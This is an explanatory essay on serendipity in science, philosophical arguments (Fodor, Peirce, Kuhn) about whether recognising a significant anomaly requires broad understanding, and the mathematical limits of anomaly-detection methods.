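# Serendipity, anomaly recognition and whether they require general understanding

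## What counts as serendipity, and the claim about general understanding

In science, serendipity means finding something valuable without looking for it, by recognising the worth of an unexpected observation. The usual examples are penicillin and the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe. Sociologists and philosophers have studied such discoveries since the 1940s, partly because of a dispute over whether governments can usefully steer research towards chosen goals.

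In a newer dispute about artificial intelligence, some people argue that only an observer with broad knowledge of the world can tell that an odd result matters, so AI systems trained on a single task cannot replace general ones in research. Others reply that software for spotting unusual data could be enough if combined with human specialists or other single-purpose tools.

### Walpole's word and Merton's three conditions

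The English writer Horace Walpole coined the word "serendipity" in a letter to his friend Horace Mann on 28 January 1754 (reproduced in The Paris Review's *The Invention of Serendipity*, 2016). Walpole had found a link between two Italian families in an old book of Venetian coats of arms. He named such discoveries after a fairy tale, "The Three Princes of Serendip" (Serendip is an old name for Sri Lanka), whose heroes kept making discoveries "by accidents and sagacity, of things which they were not in quest of". One prince worked out that a mule blind in the right eye had recently travelled the same road, because the grass had been eaten only on the left side, where it was worse. Walpole's other example was Lord Shaftesbury, who noticed at dinner how respectfully a Mrs Hyde's mother treated her and inferred that she had married the Duke of York.

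In both examples the accident supplies rather little. Anyone on the road could have seen the cropped grass, but the prince also had to know that a grazing animal eats the better grass if it can see it. Walpole added that finding something one is looking for does not count as serendipity, a restriction later writers have argued over.

The meaning of "serendipity" has since changed. Some scientists have used the word for the accidents of a situation and others for a personal capacity, according to a 2004 review in American Scientist. In everyday speech it often means only that something good happened by chance, as the language scholar Colin Gorrie observes in NPR's *The delightful history behind serendipity suggests it's not mere luck*.

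The American sociologist Robert Merton brought the word "serendipity" into social science, first in a 1945 footnote and then at length in a 1948 article. Foster and Ellis (2014) quote the article's main passages in *Serendipity and its study*. Merton described a "serendipity pattern", which he thought fairly common, in which an unanticipated, anomalous and strategic datum prompts a researcher to develop a new theory or extend an old one.

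- A datum is unanticipated when it turns up as a by-product of research on one hypothesis and bears on theories that were not in question when the work began. In 1897 Eduard Buchner was looking for a way to extract proteins from bacteria for immunisation. He found that a yeast extract with no whole cells in it still turned sugar into alcohol, a result about fermentation.
- It is anomalous when it seems inconsistent with prevailing theory or with other established facts. In 1820 Hans Christian Oersted saw a compass needle move each time he switched the current in a nearby wire, away from the position in which the earth's magnetism should have held it.
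- It is strategic when it has implications for general theory. Charles Richet, who was measuring the threshold doses of poisons, found that he could induce sensitisation to a toxic substance, and the finding led to an understanding of allergy. A reading that is odd only because somebody mislabelled a bottle is unanticipated and anomalous too, but no theory turns on it.

Merton credited the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce with seeing that a surprising fact prompts what Peirce called abduction, the step in reasoning where a researcher forms a hypothesis to explain it.

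### Yaqub's four types

Merton thought Walpole's restriction was too strict, because a research programme can reach its intended goal by a route nobody foresaw. In *Serendipity*, the innovation scholar Ohid Yaqub (2018) based a classification partly on this difference. He spent six months in Merton's archive, compiled 118 examples, and sorted them by whether the researcher was searching with a defined problem in mind and by what sort of problem the find solved.

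| Type | Search | What the find solved | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mertonian | Targeted | The problem in hand, by an unexpected route | Charles Goodyear, after a decade of trying to make rubber withstand heat and cold, accidentally let rubber and sulphur touch a hot stove |
| Walpolian | Targeted | A different problem | Buchner's cell-free fermentation |
| Bushian | Untargeted | A problem that already existed | Constantin Fahlberg, in a general research programme on sugar, noticed a sweet taste on his hands and so found saccharin |
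| Stephanian | Untargeted | A problem that came up later | Édouard Bénédictus dropped a flask in 1903 and saw that a dried film held the pieces together; he later heard about injuries from flying glass in car accidents and made safety glass |

The last two names refer to Vannevar Bush, who drew up a plan for American science policy after the Second World War, and Paula Stephan, who has written about answers to questions nobody has yet asked.

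Yaqub treats these as ideal types and warns that real cases blur. The classification depends largely on how far back one looks. Goodyear's find looks Bushian if one considers only the moment at the stove, but his ten years of searching make it Mertonian. Fahlberg had a broad remit, but a sugar import company had set up and maintained his programme, so his search was less aimless than it seems. Others draw the line elsewhere. Royston Roberts coined the term "pseudoserendipity" for finding what one wanted in a surprising way, and Pek van Andel, who collected over a thousand cases, applied it even to penicillin. The boundary matters less for understanding what recognition takes than for classifying cases, because Goodyear and Buchner each had to see the worth of something they had not expected.

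Yaqub also describes four mechanisms, two of which bear on that question. In theory-led serendipity, theory is developed enough that a deviation stands out to any observer who knows the theory. In observer-led serendipity, the discovery depends on one person's tools, habits or skills. A nurse noticed that jaundiced infants near a sunny window recovered faster, and Yaqub credits this less to theory than to the hospital ward's routine of watching and reporting. The other two mechanisms are error, such as a spill or a contaminated dish, and networks, through which a puzzled researcher reaches someone who can explain the result. Yaqub suspects that each mechanism is necessary to some degree and that none is enough alone.

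### A label that arrives afterwards

In *On serendipity in science* (2019), the philosopher Samantha Copeland argues that people can identify serendipity only in retrospect. Serendipity involves a valuable outcome as well as a surprise, and the outcome comes later. The psychiatrist John Cade saw that lithium made guinea pigs lethargic, but this observation counted as the start of a serendipitous discovery only after lithium had proved effective against mania in people.

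Copeland's most telling case comes from Bernard Barber and Renée Fox, who in 1958 described two scientists, Thomas and Kellner. Both noticed at almost the same time that their laboratory rabbits' ears had gone floppy, and both thought the reaction worth pursuing. Thomas followed it up and discovered how the enzyme papain affects ear cartilage, while Kellner went on with different work. Barber and Fox found no real difference between the two original observations, yet only Thomas's counts as serendipity. They listed several things that can stop a scientist from following up, including a shortage of rabbits or time, a stronger interest in something else, and fixed ideas about cartilage.

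This makes the historical record a biased sample, because people choose the stories based on how they ended. Ross, Copeland and Firestein (2024), in *Serendipity in Scientific Research*, call this a "publication bias" in serendipity stories. The record is mostly missing the anomalies that nobody noticed, those that somebody noticed but dropped, as Kellner did, and those that somebody chased for months and traced to a fault such as a loose cable. Without these cases, nobody can work out how often an observer with a given body of knowledge catches an anomaly that matters, or how often the same observer wastes time on one that doesn't.

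A success story about a knowledgeable discoverer shows that the discoverer had the knowledge and perhaps used it, but not that somebody who knew less would have missed the find. A story about an observer with little theory does not show that theory is dispensable either, because the many similar observers who saw nothing left no story.

Hindsight also makes the surviving stories neater. Copeland cites the philosopher Thomas Nickles, who holds that supposed breakthroughs typically begin as rather normal work and that scientists later read more meaning into them than they had. Yaqub asked only that his examples be plausible, and Merton suspected that many of the anecdotes people sent him were exaggerated or legendary. Experiments avoid part of this problem, because an experimenter can plant an anomaly and count who misses it. But this requires somebody to decide beforehand what is significant,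 and nobody does that for a working scientist.

### Anomalies, and the machines that might recognise them

An anomaly is an observation that departs from what a theory or model predicts, or from what a practised observer expects, so a result that surprises a chemist may be routine to a physicist. An artefact is an anomaly caused by the instrument, the data handling or the surroundings rather than by the thing under study. An observer's attentional set is what the task has prepared them to treat as relevant, and an anomaly may fall outside it.

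Several kinds of machine come into the dispute, and people often speak of them all as "AI".

- A narrow predictor is a model that has learned from one kind of data to predict one kind of outcome. An example would be a program that takes in the structure of a molecule and estimates whether it will stop a bacterium from growing.
- An anomaly detector is an algorithm that gives each observation a score for how unusual it is and flags the highest scores.
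- A general model is one that has learned from very wide data and that people can use for many tasks. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, are the main example.
- A research agent is a general model with tools and a loop in which it plans, runs and interprets studies.

A world model is an internal representation of how things work that lets a system make inferences beyond the task it learned. The prince's knowledge of mules, eyes and grass is a small piece of one. The definitions don't settle the empirical questions of whether any particular general model has a broad world model and whether a narrow predictor might learn part of one during training.

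### Four steps of recognition

"Noticing" an anomaly covers several different achievements. The following breakdown into four steps is this reference's own.

1. Registering the anomaly: the observer, or the machine, picks the observation out as unexpected.
2. Ruling out an artefact: somebody checks that the instrument, the data handling or the surroundings did not produce it.
3. Judging its significance: somebody sees what it would mean for a theory, a problem or a practical use.
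4. Following it up: somebody spends time and resources to find out what is going on.

The biochemist Peter Agre's discovery of a channel protein in cell membranes, one of Yaqub's examples, goes through all four. Agre was trying to isolate a blood group antigen, and a second protein kept appearing in his tests. At first it seemed to be an artefact, either a contaminant or a breakdown product of the isolation procedure. But it showed up in all types of cells, which was hard to explain by a fault in one preparation. The idea that gave the protein its significance came from Agre's former haematology professor, who had not been running the tests. When Agre visited, the professor suggested that the protein might be a membrane channel, and Agre went on to prove it.

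Ross and colleagues similarly divide Jocelyn Bell's discovery of pulsars into the accidental observation, the recognition that it was notable, and the work of someone with the expertise and networks to make the most of it. The four-step version makes the check for artefacts a separate step because it requires different knowledge, namely how the equipment behaves and what in the building or the weather might disturb it. The steps need not come in strict order, since a researcher who already suspects that a result is important has more reason to check thoroughly for artefacts.

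### The two claims

The generality claim is that recognising a significant anomaly requires a broad world model. As an argument it runs as follows.

1. To recognise a significant anomaly, an observer must see how it bears on some theory, problem or use outside the task at hand.
2. Nobody can say in advance which theory, problem or use that will be, or which field it will come from.
3. An observer who is to recognise such anomalies reliably must therefore have knowledge that spans many fields, and must be able to draw inferences from it that go beyond any task the observer has learned.
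4. Knowledge of that kind is a broad world model.
5. Conclusion: reliable recognition of significant anomalies requires a broad world model.

The conclusion about AI needs one more premise, that narrow predictors have no broad world model. If that is true, they cannot replace general models in research, at least where progress depends on recognising the unexpected. The argument is about what systems can do reliably, so one lucky discovery by a narrow system would not refute it. The first premise also fits some of Yaqub's types better than others. It describes Buchner's case well but Goodyear's less well, because Goodyear's accident concerned a problem he was already working on.

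The substitution claim is that anomaly detectors, combined with specialists or other narrow tools, can replace that broad world model by dividing the work among them.

1. An anomaly detector can pick out unusual observations without any knowledge of why they might matter.
2. Specialists, or further narrow tools, can check each flagged observation for artefacts and judge what it means for their own field.
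3. Enough specialists or tools will between them cover the fields in which the significance may lie.
4. Conclusion: the combination can do what a single observer with a broad world model does.

The generality claim is mainly about the third step, judging significance. It also applies to the second, because almost anything in the surroundings can cause an artefact. The substitution claim divides the first three steps between the detector, which registers the anomaly, and specialists or other tools, which do the checking and judging. Neither claim has much to do with the fourth step, which in the case of the rabbits depended on time, supplies and competing interests.

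The substitution claim has two versions, which conflict with the generality claim to different degrees. In the first, the partners are human specialists, who also have wide general knowledge. Someone who holds this version can accept that recognition requires a broad world model and claim only that the machine need not have it. In the second, the partners are other narrow tools, so no single partner has a broad world model, and this version contradicts the generality claim.

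## The philosophical argument that significance depends on everything one knows

The claim that recognizing an anomaly's significance requires general understanding depends on the assumption that nobody can tell in advance which theory or field an anomaly will bear on. The American philosopher Jerry Fodor defended a broader version of that assumption in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) and returned to it in *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000). He was writing about the human mind and used scientific reasoning as a model for it.

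### Fodor's argument

Fodor thought that modules carry out perception. *Precis of The Modularity of Mind* (Fodor, 1985) compares a module to a special-purpose computer that has its own database and draws inferences only from its current input and that database. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because the arrowheads at their ends point in different directions. They still look unequal after the viewer has measured them, because the visual system has no access to the viewer's memory of the measurement. Fodor called this restriction informational encapsulation.

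He argued that thinking cannot work in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) sets out his reasoning in steps, which come to this:

1. The mind's central systems decide what to believe.
2. Deciding what to believe is isotropic and Quinean.
3. An encapsulated system cannot carry out a process with those two properties.
4. Modules are encapsulated.
5. Conclusion: the central systems are not modules.

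A process is isotropic if anything one knows could in principle be relevant to anything else one believes. In Fodor's words, "our botany constrains our astronomy, if only we could think of ways" to connect them. A process is Quinean, after the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, if the support for a hypothesis depends on properties of the whole body of belief, such as how simple it is and how much of it would have to change to accommodate the hypothesis.

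The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *So How Does the Mind Work?* (2005), gives an example of such a connection, although he rejects Fodor's conclusion. A definition of art may depend on whether all human cultures make art, which may depend on how old art is. Researchers estimate its age partly by radiocarbon dating of cave paintings, which relies on the physics of radioactive decay. A change in the physics could therefore alter the definition of art.

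Suppose a laboratory measures a decay rate that differs from the accepted one. Somebody who knew everything about decay and nothing about archaeology could not see what the measurement meant for cave paintings. This is isotropy, and it bears on judging significance. The physicists must also decide whether to accept the measurement and revise whatever else rests on the old rate, or keep the old rate and attribute the discrepancy to the detector. To choose, they have to compare two whole bodies of belief, so the Quinean property bears on ruling out a measurement artefact.

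Like one of Fodor's modules, a narrow predictor has a restricted store of information. Fodor did not think the expert systems and special-purpose heuristics of his day explained thinking, and he dismissed them as "jumped-up habits".

But his claim is about what could be relevant in principle, not how often a distant fact matters in practice. The encyclopedia mentions real connections between astronomy and archaeology and between solar physics and evolutionary theory, so such links do occur. If most significant anomalies matter chiefly within the field where they turn up, a narrow expert could still recognise most of them. Only counts of actual discoveries can show whether most anomalies are like this.

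### The frame problem

Even with all the relevant knowledge within reach, a reasoner must pick out the few pieces that matter. Fodor connected this difficulty with the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969 as a technical problem in AI. They wanted to state in logic what an action changes without listing everything it leaves alone. A program cannot deduce that a chair painted blue and then carried into the garden is still blue if its only rules are that painting an object changes its colour and moving it changes its position. A programmer can add a rule for each property that an action leaves unchanged, but M actions and N properties require almost M × N extra rules. The technical problem is now more or less solved, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*.

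Philosophers use the same name for the wider question of how a reasoner can act on what is relevant without first considering everything that isn't. The encyclopedia's example is a robot that takes a tea-cup from a cupboard. The robot must update its record of where the cup is, and where the spoon is if there is one in the cup, but not its record of the room temperature. Telling the robot to consider only the relevant facts would not help, because relevance depends on the task. A robot making tea needs to know that the cup is now within reach of the pot, while one cleaning the cupboard needs to know that the shelf is clear. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought this led to a regress, because a rule for recognising the context would need a wider context of its own.

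Search engines solve only part of the problem. They can quickly find pages containing both "banana" and "mandolin", but the user must first have some reason to suspect that the two are connected. A researcher with an odd measurement faces the same difficulty. The fact that would explain it may be in the library, or even in the researcher's own memory, and still not come to mind.

Fodor's argument is awkward to use in favour of general AI. He aimed it at classical computation, in which a system applies rules to sentence-like symbols, and giving such a system more knowledge only makes the problem worse. In 2000 he advised cognitive scientists to leave the problem alone until somebody had a good idea. Large language models are not classical systems in this sense, since they learn numerical connection strengths from text. His argument therefore does not directly target them, but this does not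 show that they pick out the right facts, and some philosophers think the frame problem arises for neural networks too. The argument counts against narrow systems but does not show that any particular broad system would do better.

### Peirce on abduction

In his 2000 book Fodor used the word "abduction" for inference to the best explanation, which includes choosing between hypotheses that are already on the table. Charles Sanders Peirce, who gave the word its place in philosophy, was more interested in how a hypothesis gets onto the table. In lectures at Harvard in 1903 he described the inference in this form:

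1. Somebody observes a surprising fact, C.
2. If A were true, C would be a matter of course.
3. Conclusion: there is reason to suspect that A is true.

The conclusion is only a suspicion, which the researcher then has to test. For Peter Agre, C was the unexplained protein, and A was the idea that it formed a membrane channel, which many types of cell might have.

The hypothesis A already appears in the second line, so somebody must have thought of it before the inference can go through. In Agre's case, his former professor thought of it. Peirce recognised that there are far more conceivable hypotheses than anyone could test, and he credited people with a natural tendency to guess right. But this does little to explain how they do it, and Fodor found the same gap in theories of relevance.

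### Kuhn on knowing what to expect

A fact can surprise only someone who expected something else. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn argued that the person who notices something new is ordinarily the one who knows precisely what to expect. He called the achievements and standards that guide work in a field a "paradigm", and held that a more precise paradigm makes anomalies easier to detect. His evidence included an experiment in which people misidentified altered playing cards.

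Suppose two people see an instrument read 110. One knows that it should read 100, give or take 1, so the reading is off by ten times the usual error. The other expects about 100, give or take 20, and sees nothing odd. The first person's advantage comes entirely from knowledge of one instrument. A narrow predictor can supply this kind of expectation, as a number with a margin of error. So narrow expertise may well be better than broad but vague knowledge for noticing an anomaly.

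Precise expectations help less with the later steps. An expert on the instrument knows its usual faults, but may not know that somebody in the next room has just switched on equipment that interferes with it. Knowing that a reading is ten units too high does not explain the excess. Radio astronomers at Bell Labs found unexplained noise in an antenna they understood very well, but they learned what it might mean from physicists at Princeton.

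Kuhn also saw a drawback in the training that produces precise expectations. Scientists often suppress basic novelties at first, because these threaten commitments on which the rest of their work depends. He added that the inventors of new paradigms had almost always been very young or very new to the field. The newcomers fit Fodor's account fairly well, since they bring knowledge from other fields. The young fit it less well, because their advantage is a weaker attachment to the old theory, which has little to do with breadth of knowledge.

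### Replies that rely on cheap rules or looser modules

Sperber and Wilson (1996), in *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*, deny that people ever consider all the relevant evidence. When you choose a dish for your grandmother, you may remember that she likes Italian food and raves about a restaurant known for its osso buco. Your choice is still reasonable even if you don't remember that she once complained about the quality of veal.

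They hold that a piece of information is more relevant the more it affects what one believes and the less effort it takes to process. Someone with a lottery ticket learns more from "you have won $500" than from "you have won $10, $500 or $1000", since the first statement implies the second and takes no more effort to understand. On their account, a mind can begin with what is easiest to notice and what is easiest to recall. It then puts more effort into lines of thought whose effects are growing and drops those whose effects are shrinking.

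Fodor's objection to heuristics in general is that choosing the right one takes as much knowledge as solving the original problem. An investor who can't decide whether to buy potato futures might follow Jones's advice, but must then decide how far to trust Jones about potatoes. Pinker replies that real investors follow their brothers-in-law and glossy brochures, and often lose money. If people can't reliably judge relevance, psychologists don't have to explain how they do it.

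This is a persuasive account of everyday thinking, but it explains scientific discovery much less well, because the cases that need explaining there are those in which somebody did get it right. Sperber and Wilson accept that their procedure would abandon some lines of thought with great hidden potential and would leave an individual with an extremely slim chance of making a true scientific discovery. The procedure is especially likely to pass over an anomaly from outside the task, because such an anomaly takes effort to understand and at first changes few beliefs.

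The philosopher Peter Carruthers, who thinks that the whole mind consists of modules, responds by loosening Fodor's definition of a module. Fodor's modules can use no outside information while they work, but Carruthers's can use some, but not all, of it. *The Mind is a System of Selected Modules* criticizes philosophers for still judging such theories by Fodor's definition. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Carruthers's modules count as unencapsulated in Fodor's sense, so the original argument survives. Similarly, AI tools that can consult one another are no longer sealed off, but the difficulty becomes deciding which tool should consult which.

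Richard Samuels argues that a system can have access to everything in a store of information without searching all of it, much as a reader uses an index. This answers the worry that a mind with very broad knowledge would be hopelessly slow. It removes an obstacle to building broad systems, but gives no reason to think that narrow ones can do without breadth.

Pinker also offers a mechanism. In a constraint satisfaction network, each node represents a possible state of affairs, and connections raise or lower confidence in one node according to confidence in others. Each adjustment is local, but the whole network can settle into a consistent set of beliefs. Someone who knows that mercury is a liquid metal may think of water, remember that water is liquid only at certain temperatures, and conclude that whether a metal is liquid also depends on temperature. This is a good answer to Fodor's doubt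 that local operations could respond to properties of a whole system of belief. But it works because the facts about mercury and water are in the same network, and a network that held only facts about metals could not support the comparison.

*Yes, it does*, another reply to Fodor's 2000 book, separates his worry about global properties such as simplicity from his worry about relevance. Ludwig and Schneider (2008), in *Fodor's Challenge to the Classical Computational Theory of Mind*, argue that his case from context-sensitive properties of thoughts defeats itself. Even if they are right, a researcher still has to work out what an anomaly is relevant to.

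### Knowledge spread over several people

Fodor's evidence from science may tell us little about any one mind, because science is the work of many people over a long time. Pinker makes this objection, noting that thousands of scientists pool their results and criticise one another, and that historians then leave out most of the false starts. Fodor had considered the objection but replied only that human cognition could hardly have changed radically a few hundred years ago. Pinker rightly calls this a non sequitur, because the relevant comparison is between one mind and a whole community. Sperber and Wilson similarly think that an isolated individual has no chance of making a true scientific discovery, and that lasting collective work comes closer to the rationality Fodor described.

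Of all the replies, this one bears most directly on judging significance. On this view, an anomaly may matter to any field, but one observer doesn't have to know all the fields. In the radiocarbon example, a physicist could announce the new decay rate, an archaeologist could recalculate the age of the paintings, and a philosopher of art could read the archaeologist's paper. None of them needs to see the whole chain, because each intermediate result is interesting in its own field and is stated in terms the next person understands.

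It works less well when only someone with both halves of a connection in mind can see it. Fodor thought analogy was the purest case of isotropy, because it carries information between subjects that nobody had thought relevant to each other. If one specialist knows the anomaly and another knows the analogous case, each may find nothing remarkable in what they know.

Another question is which specialists should hear about each anomaly. Murray Shanahan and Bernard Baars proposed in 2005 that no central process in the brain judges relevance. In their theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, many specialist processes work in parallel, and a shared workspace brings together their contributions. A laboratory could imitate this by sending every flagged observation to every specialist. With 1,000 observations and 50 specialists, that means 50,000 judgements, in nearly all of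 which the specialist would find the observation uninteresting. Software might make that many judgements quickly, but people could not, so somebody would have to choose whom to ask. Choosing well requires a rough idea of what the anomaly might be about.

The human example also supports one version of the substitution claim better than another. Every member of a scientific community has broad everyday knowledge and can talk to people in other fields. The success of these communities makes it plausible that an anomaly detector working with human specialists could manage without a machine with broad understanding, but it is much weaker evidence that narrow tools could manage with only each other.

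### Who makes the two claims about AI

People who write about AI and discovery seldom state either claim in full. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, sometimes sounds as if he holds the generality claim. In *The Einstein AI model* (2025), he predicts that current methods will produce AI systems that resemble obedient students, answering known questions well but not challenging what they have learned. His closest example to an overlooked observation is CRISPR, which scientists had long regarded as a bacterial immune system before Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier proposed using it to edit genes. He does not discuss how a machine should handle an unexpected laboratory result.

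Wolf's complaint counts against a simple version of the generality claim. He wrote that the language models of early 2025 already had all of humanity's knowledge in memory but had not produced new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts. If he was right, breadth of knowledge was not sufficient, though it might still be necessary. Nolan (2025), in *AI is more likely to create a generation of 'yes-men on servers'*, reports that Wolf was still sceptical about AI discoveries in June 2025.

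TechTalks' *Staying curious in the age of AI-powered scientific discovery* (2025) starts with accidents, including the chocolate bar that melted in Percy Spencer's pocket while he was working on radar equipment, which led to the microwave oven. According to the article, people will probably keep a large advantage, at least for now, when nobody knows what the question is. It compares people with machines, so it leaves open whether a general model would do better than a narrow one.

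*What Gets Lost When Science Is Optimised*, a post on Springer Nature's community site, deals with anomalies most directly. It argues that automated systems register surprise only if someone has encoded it as a metric, and that automated pipelines commonly filter out or correct deviations that might have led to discoveries. An anomaly detector does encode surprise as a metric, so the first complaint describes a design choice more than a limit on machines. The post's better argument is that if the designers left out the variable in which a novelty would appear, a larger model of the same kind will not find it. The post presents no measurements. It recommends that pipelines keep anomalies and that people examine them, which is close to the first version of the substitution claim, with a person doing the judging.

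Two AI design proposals bear less directly on the dispute. In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system with no goals of its own. It would combine a world model that generates theories to explain data with a component that answers questions using those theories. The proposal gives up agency but keeps the world model, so it does not support the view that a world model is unnecessary. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) fits the substitution claim better. Drexler argues that developers could reach general capability through a large collection of services, each built for a limited range of tasks, without building a single general agent. Anyone applying this to unexpected results would still have to explain which service determines what an odd result is about.

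## What an anomaly score can and cannot detect

The substitution claim assumes that an anomaly detector can pick out unusual observations without knowing why they might matter. A detector trained on labelled examples of past anomalies tends to learn the known kinds and miss new ones, as Szalai and Horváth (2026) point out in *RIFT*. Most detectors therefore work without labels, and they need a definition of "unusual" that a computer can calculate from the data alone.

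### Three ways to compute a score

One definition of an anomaly is an improbable record. The detector estimates a probability density p(x), which is high where records crowd together and low where they are sparse. It flags a record x if p(x) ≤ λ, and the user picks the cut-off λ so that, say, 95% of ordinary records have a density above it. If readings follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the anomaly score −ln p(x) equals (x − μ)²/(2σ²) plus a constant. With μ = 100 and σ = 1, a reading of 101 scores 0.5 above the constant and a reading of 110 scores 50 above it.

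An autoencoder, a type of neural network, gives a different score. Its encoder f compresses a record x into a shorter code, and its decoder g rebuilds an approximate copy of the record from that code. Training adjusts both to minimize the average of ‖x − g(f(x))‖², the squared distance between a record and its copy. The code is too short to hold everything, so the network learns the regularities of common records. It makes larger errors on records that break those regularities, and the size of the error is the anomaly score.

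Principal component analysis, an older method, does the same with straight lines and planes, which makes the arithmetic easy. Suppose that in normal records the second number is always twice the first, so one number is enough for the code. The method restores (3, 6) exactly and gives it a score of 0. The point (3, 1) is off the line, so the method replaces it with the nearest point on the line, (1, 2), and gives it a score of 2² + 1² = 5. But (300, 600) also scores 0, even if no normal record has a first number above 10. A density detector would flag that record.

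The isolation forest, which Liu, Ting and Zhou introduced in 2008, measures how quickly random cuts separate a record from the others:

1. Draw a random sample of ψ records.
2. Pick a feature at random, pick a cut-off at random between its lowest and highest values in the sample, and split the sample there.
3. Keep splitting each part in the same way until every record is alone or the tree reaches a maximum depth.
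4. Count the splits needed to isolate the record x. This is its path length, h(x).
5. Build many such trees and take the average path length, E[h(x)].
6. Compute the score s(x) = 2^(−E[h(x)]/c(ψ)), where c(ψ) = 2(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(ψ−1)) − 2(ψ−1)/ψ. The term c(ψ) corrects for the sample size.

Scores closer to 1 are more anomalous. For the four readings 1, 2, 3 and 10, the first cut falls between 3 and 10 with probability 7/9, isolating the 10 immediately. Szalai and Horváth quote an exact formula for one-dimensional data, which gives average path lengths of 1.24 for the 10 and 2.88 for the 2. Since c(4) is 2.17, the 10 scores 0.67 and the 2 scores 0.40.

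Pelletier (2024), in *On the statistical properties of the isolation forest anomaly detection method*, proves that isolation forest is effective at finding geometrically isolated points, but adds that its statistical properties are little understood. The original version cuts along one feature at a time, which distorts the scores. *Extended Isolation Forest* (2018) corrects this with tilted cuts. Several anomalies that lie close together can look like a small normal region, so the method can miss them.

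### The same crystals measured three ways

All of these methods take the features as given. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that even a perfectly estimated density cannot define an anomaly. They start from the principle that, with unlimited data, whether an object is anomalous should not depend on how someone records it. If an invertible function f converts one record into another, both contain the same information, so a detector should flag the same objects either way.

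Density detectors don't obey this principle. If z = f(x), the change-of-variables formula in one dimension is

p_Z(z) = p_X(x) / |f′(x)|

Density falls where f spreads points apart and rises where f squeezes them together.

Suppose a laboratory grows cubic crystals with sides between 0 and 1 mm, and the density of side lengths is p(x) = 2x, so larger crystals are more common. The laboratory could record each crystal's side, the area of one face or its volume. The detector flags the 5% of crystals with the lowest density.

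| Recorded feature | Density for a 0.1 mm crystal | Density for a 0.9 mm crystal | Crystals flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side, x | 0.2 | 1.8 | Sides below 0.22 mm |
| Face area, x² | 1 | 1 | None stand out |
| Volume, x³ | 6.7 | 0.74 | Sides above 0.97 mm |

A detector that uses side lengths flags the smallest crystals, and one that uses volumes flags the largest, even though both have the exact density. The 1% of crystals with sides under 0.1 mm are spread over a tenth of the range of side lengths but only a thousandth of the range of volumes, so their density is low by side length and high by volume.

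Face area flattens the density here because x² is the cumulative distribution function, the share of crystals with sides no longer than x. Converting one-dimensional data with its cumulative distribution function always gives a uniform density, and Le Lan and Dinh use an equivalent construction for any number of dimensions. They also show how to build a conversion that gives every point any chosen density, so the ranking can be in any order.

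The isolation forest has a similar weakness. If a change of scale leaves the readings 1, 2 and 3 unchanged but moves 10 to 4, the average path length is 1.83 for both the lowest and the highest reading, so both get the same anomaly score.

Scientists don't choose their measurements arbitrarily, so one could object that the principle asks too much. But a chemist who knows that side length is the right measure for some purpose is using knowledge of crystals, and that knowledge determines which crystals the detector flags. Le Lan and Dinh conclude that people who use density should state their assumptions, not that density is useless.

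### Foreign images that scored as more normal

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) had already shown density detectors failing in practice. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, they trained a network called Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of things such as dogs, horses and trucks, and tested it on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. They expected Glow to give the house numbers a lower density because it had not been trained on any.

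A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 photographs gave pictures of house numbers a higher density than new CIFAR-10 photographs. In bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a higher density, the new photographs averaged 3.46 and the house numbers 2.39. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers, so the difference comes to about 3,300 bits per image, or a density roughly 2^3,300 times higher. A Glow model trained on pictures of clothing likewise gave handwritten digits a higher density than new pictures of clothing, and two other kinds of network showed the same effect. However, a model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 photographs a higher density than new house numbers.

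A bell curve in 3,072 dimensions helps show how this can happen. The density is highest at the centre, but nearly all samples lie about 55 standard deviations (the square root of 3,072) away from it. A blank image at the centre would have the highest density but look nothing like a sample.

One response was a typicality test, which flags records whose log density is far above or below the average. It would catch the blank image. But Le Lan and Dinh show that this test also fails if the data are converted to a uniform density, since every record then has exactly the average value. Other researchers have proposed correcting the density for image complexity, or using a different score called likelihood regret. *The SVHN Dataset Is Deceptive for Probabilistic Generative Models* (2023) attributes misleading results to a distribution mismatch in the house-number set. That mismatch can't explain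 the result of the clothing experiment, which didn't use house numbers.

The experiment is old, and Nalisnick and colleagues used a version of Glow small enough for a single graphics processor, so better networks may do better on these images. They wouldn't solve the problem with the crystals, because the density there was already perfect. A score that divides one density by another does solve it, because the factor |f′(x)| cancels, but someone must then choose the second density.

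### Every test favours some departures

A researcher may suspect that a whole batch of records is odd even though no single record is. Statisticians check this with a goodness-of-fit test, which measures how well a sample matches a specified distribution. They often use a general-purpose version when they don't know what kind of departure to expect. *Global Power Functions of Goodness of Fit Tests* (Janssen, 2000) proves that any such test has good power (a good chance of detecting a departure) against only a limited set of alternatives. Against the rest, the test gives a positive result hardly more often than it would if there were no departure.

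Imagine the possible departures as ripples in the distribution, one with a single wave, the next with two waves, and so on without end. Let α be the test's false-alarm rate and K the size of the ripples relative to what the sample can reveal. Janssen's bound is

Σ (power − α)² ≤ α(1 − α)(e^(K²) − 1)

with the sum taken over all the ripples. If α is 5% and K is 2, a test designed for one particular ripple would notice it 64% of the time. The right-hand side comes to 2.55. A test that notices a ripple half the time uses up 0.45², or about 0.2, of this total. So no test can notice more than 12 of the ripples half the time, out of infinitely many. A larger sample makes fainter ripples visible, but at the new level of faintness the limit is still 12.

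The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a popular general-purpose test, is mainly sensitive to a shift in the median. Tests whose target is chosen from the data are also limited. Janssen (2003), in *Which power of goodness of fit tests can really be expected*, finds that none of them is best overall.

The theorem applies to faint departures. Given enough data, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detects any fixed departure, and an observation as obvious as a dead patch on a culture plate doesn't need a subtle test. For faint departures, Janssen advises statisticians to learn which ones their tests are most sensitive to and to choose a test using what they know about the experiment.

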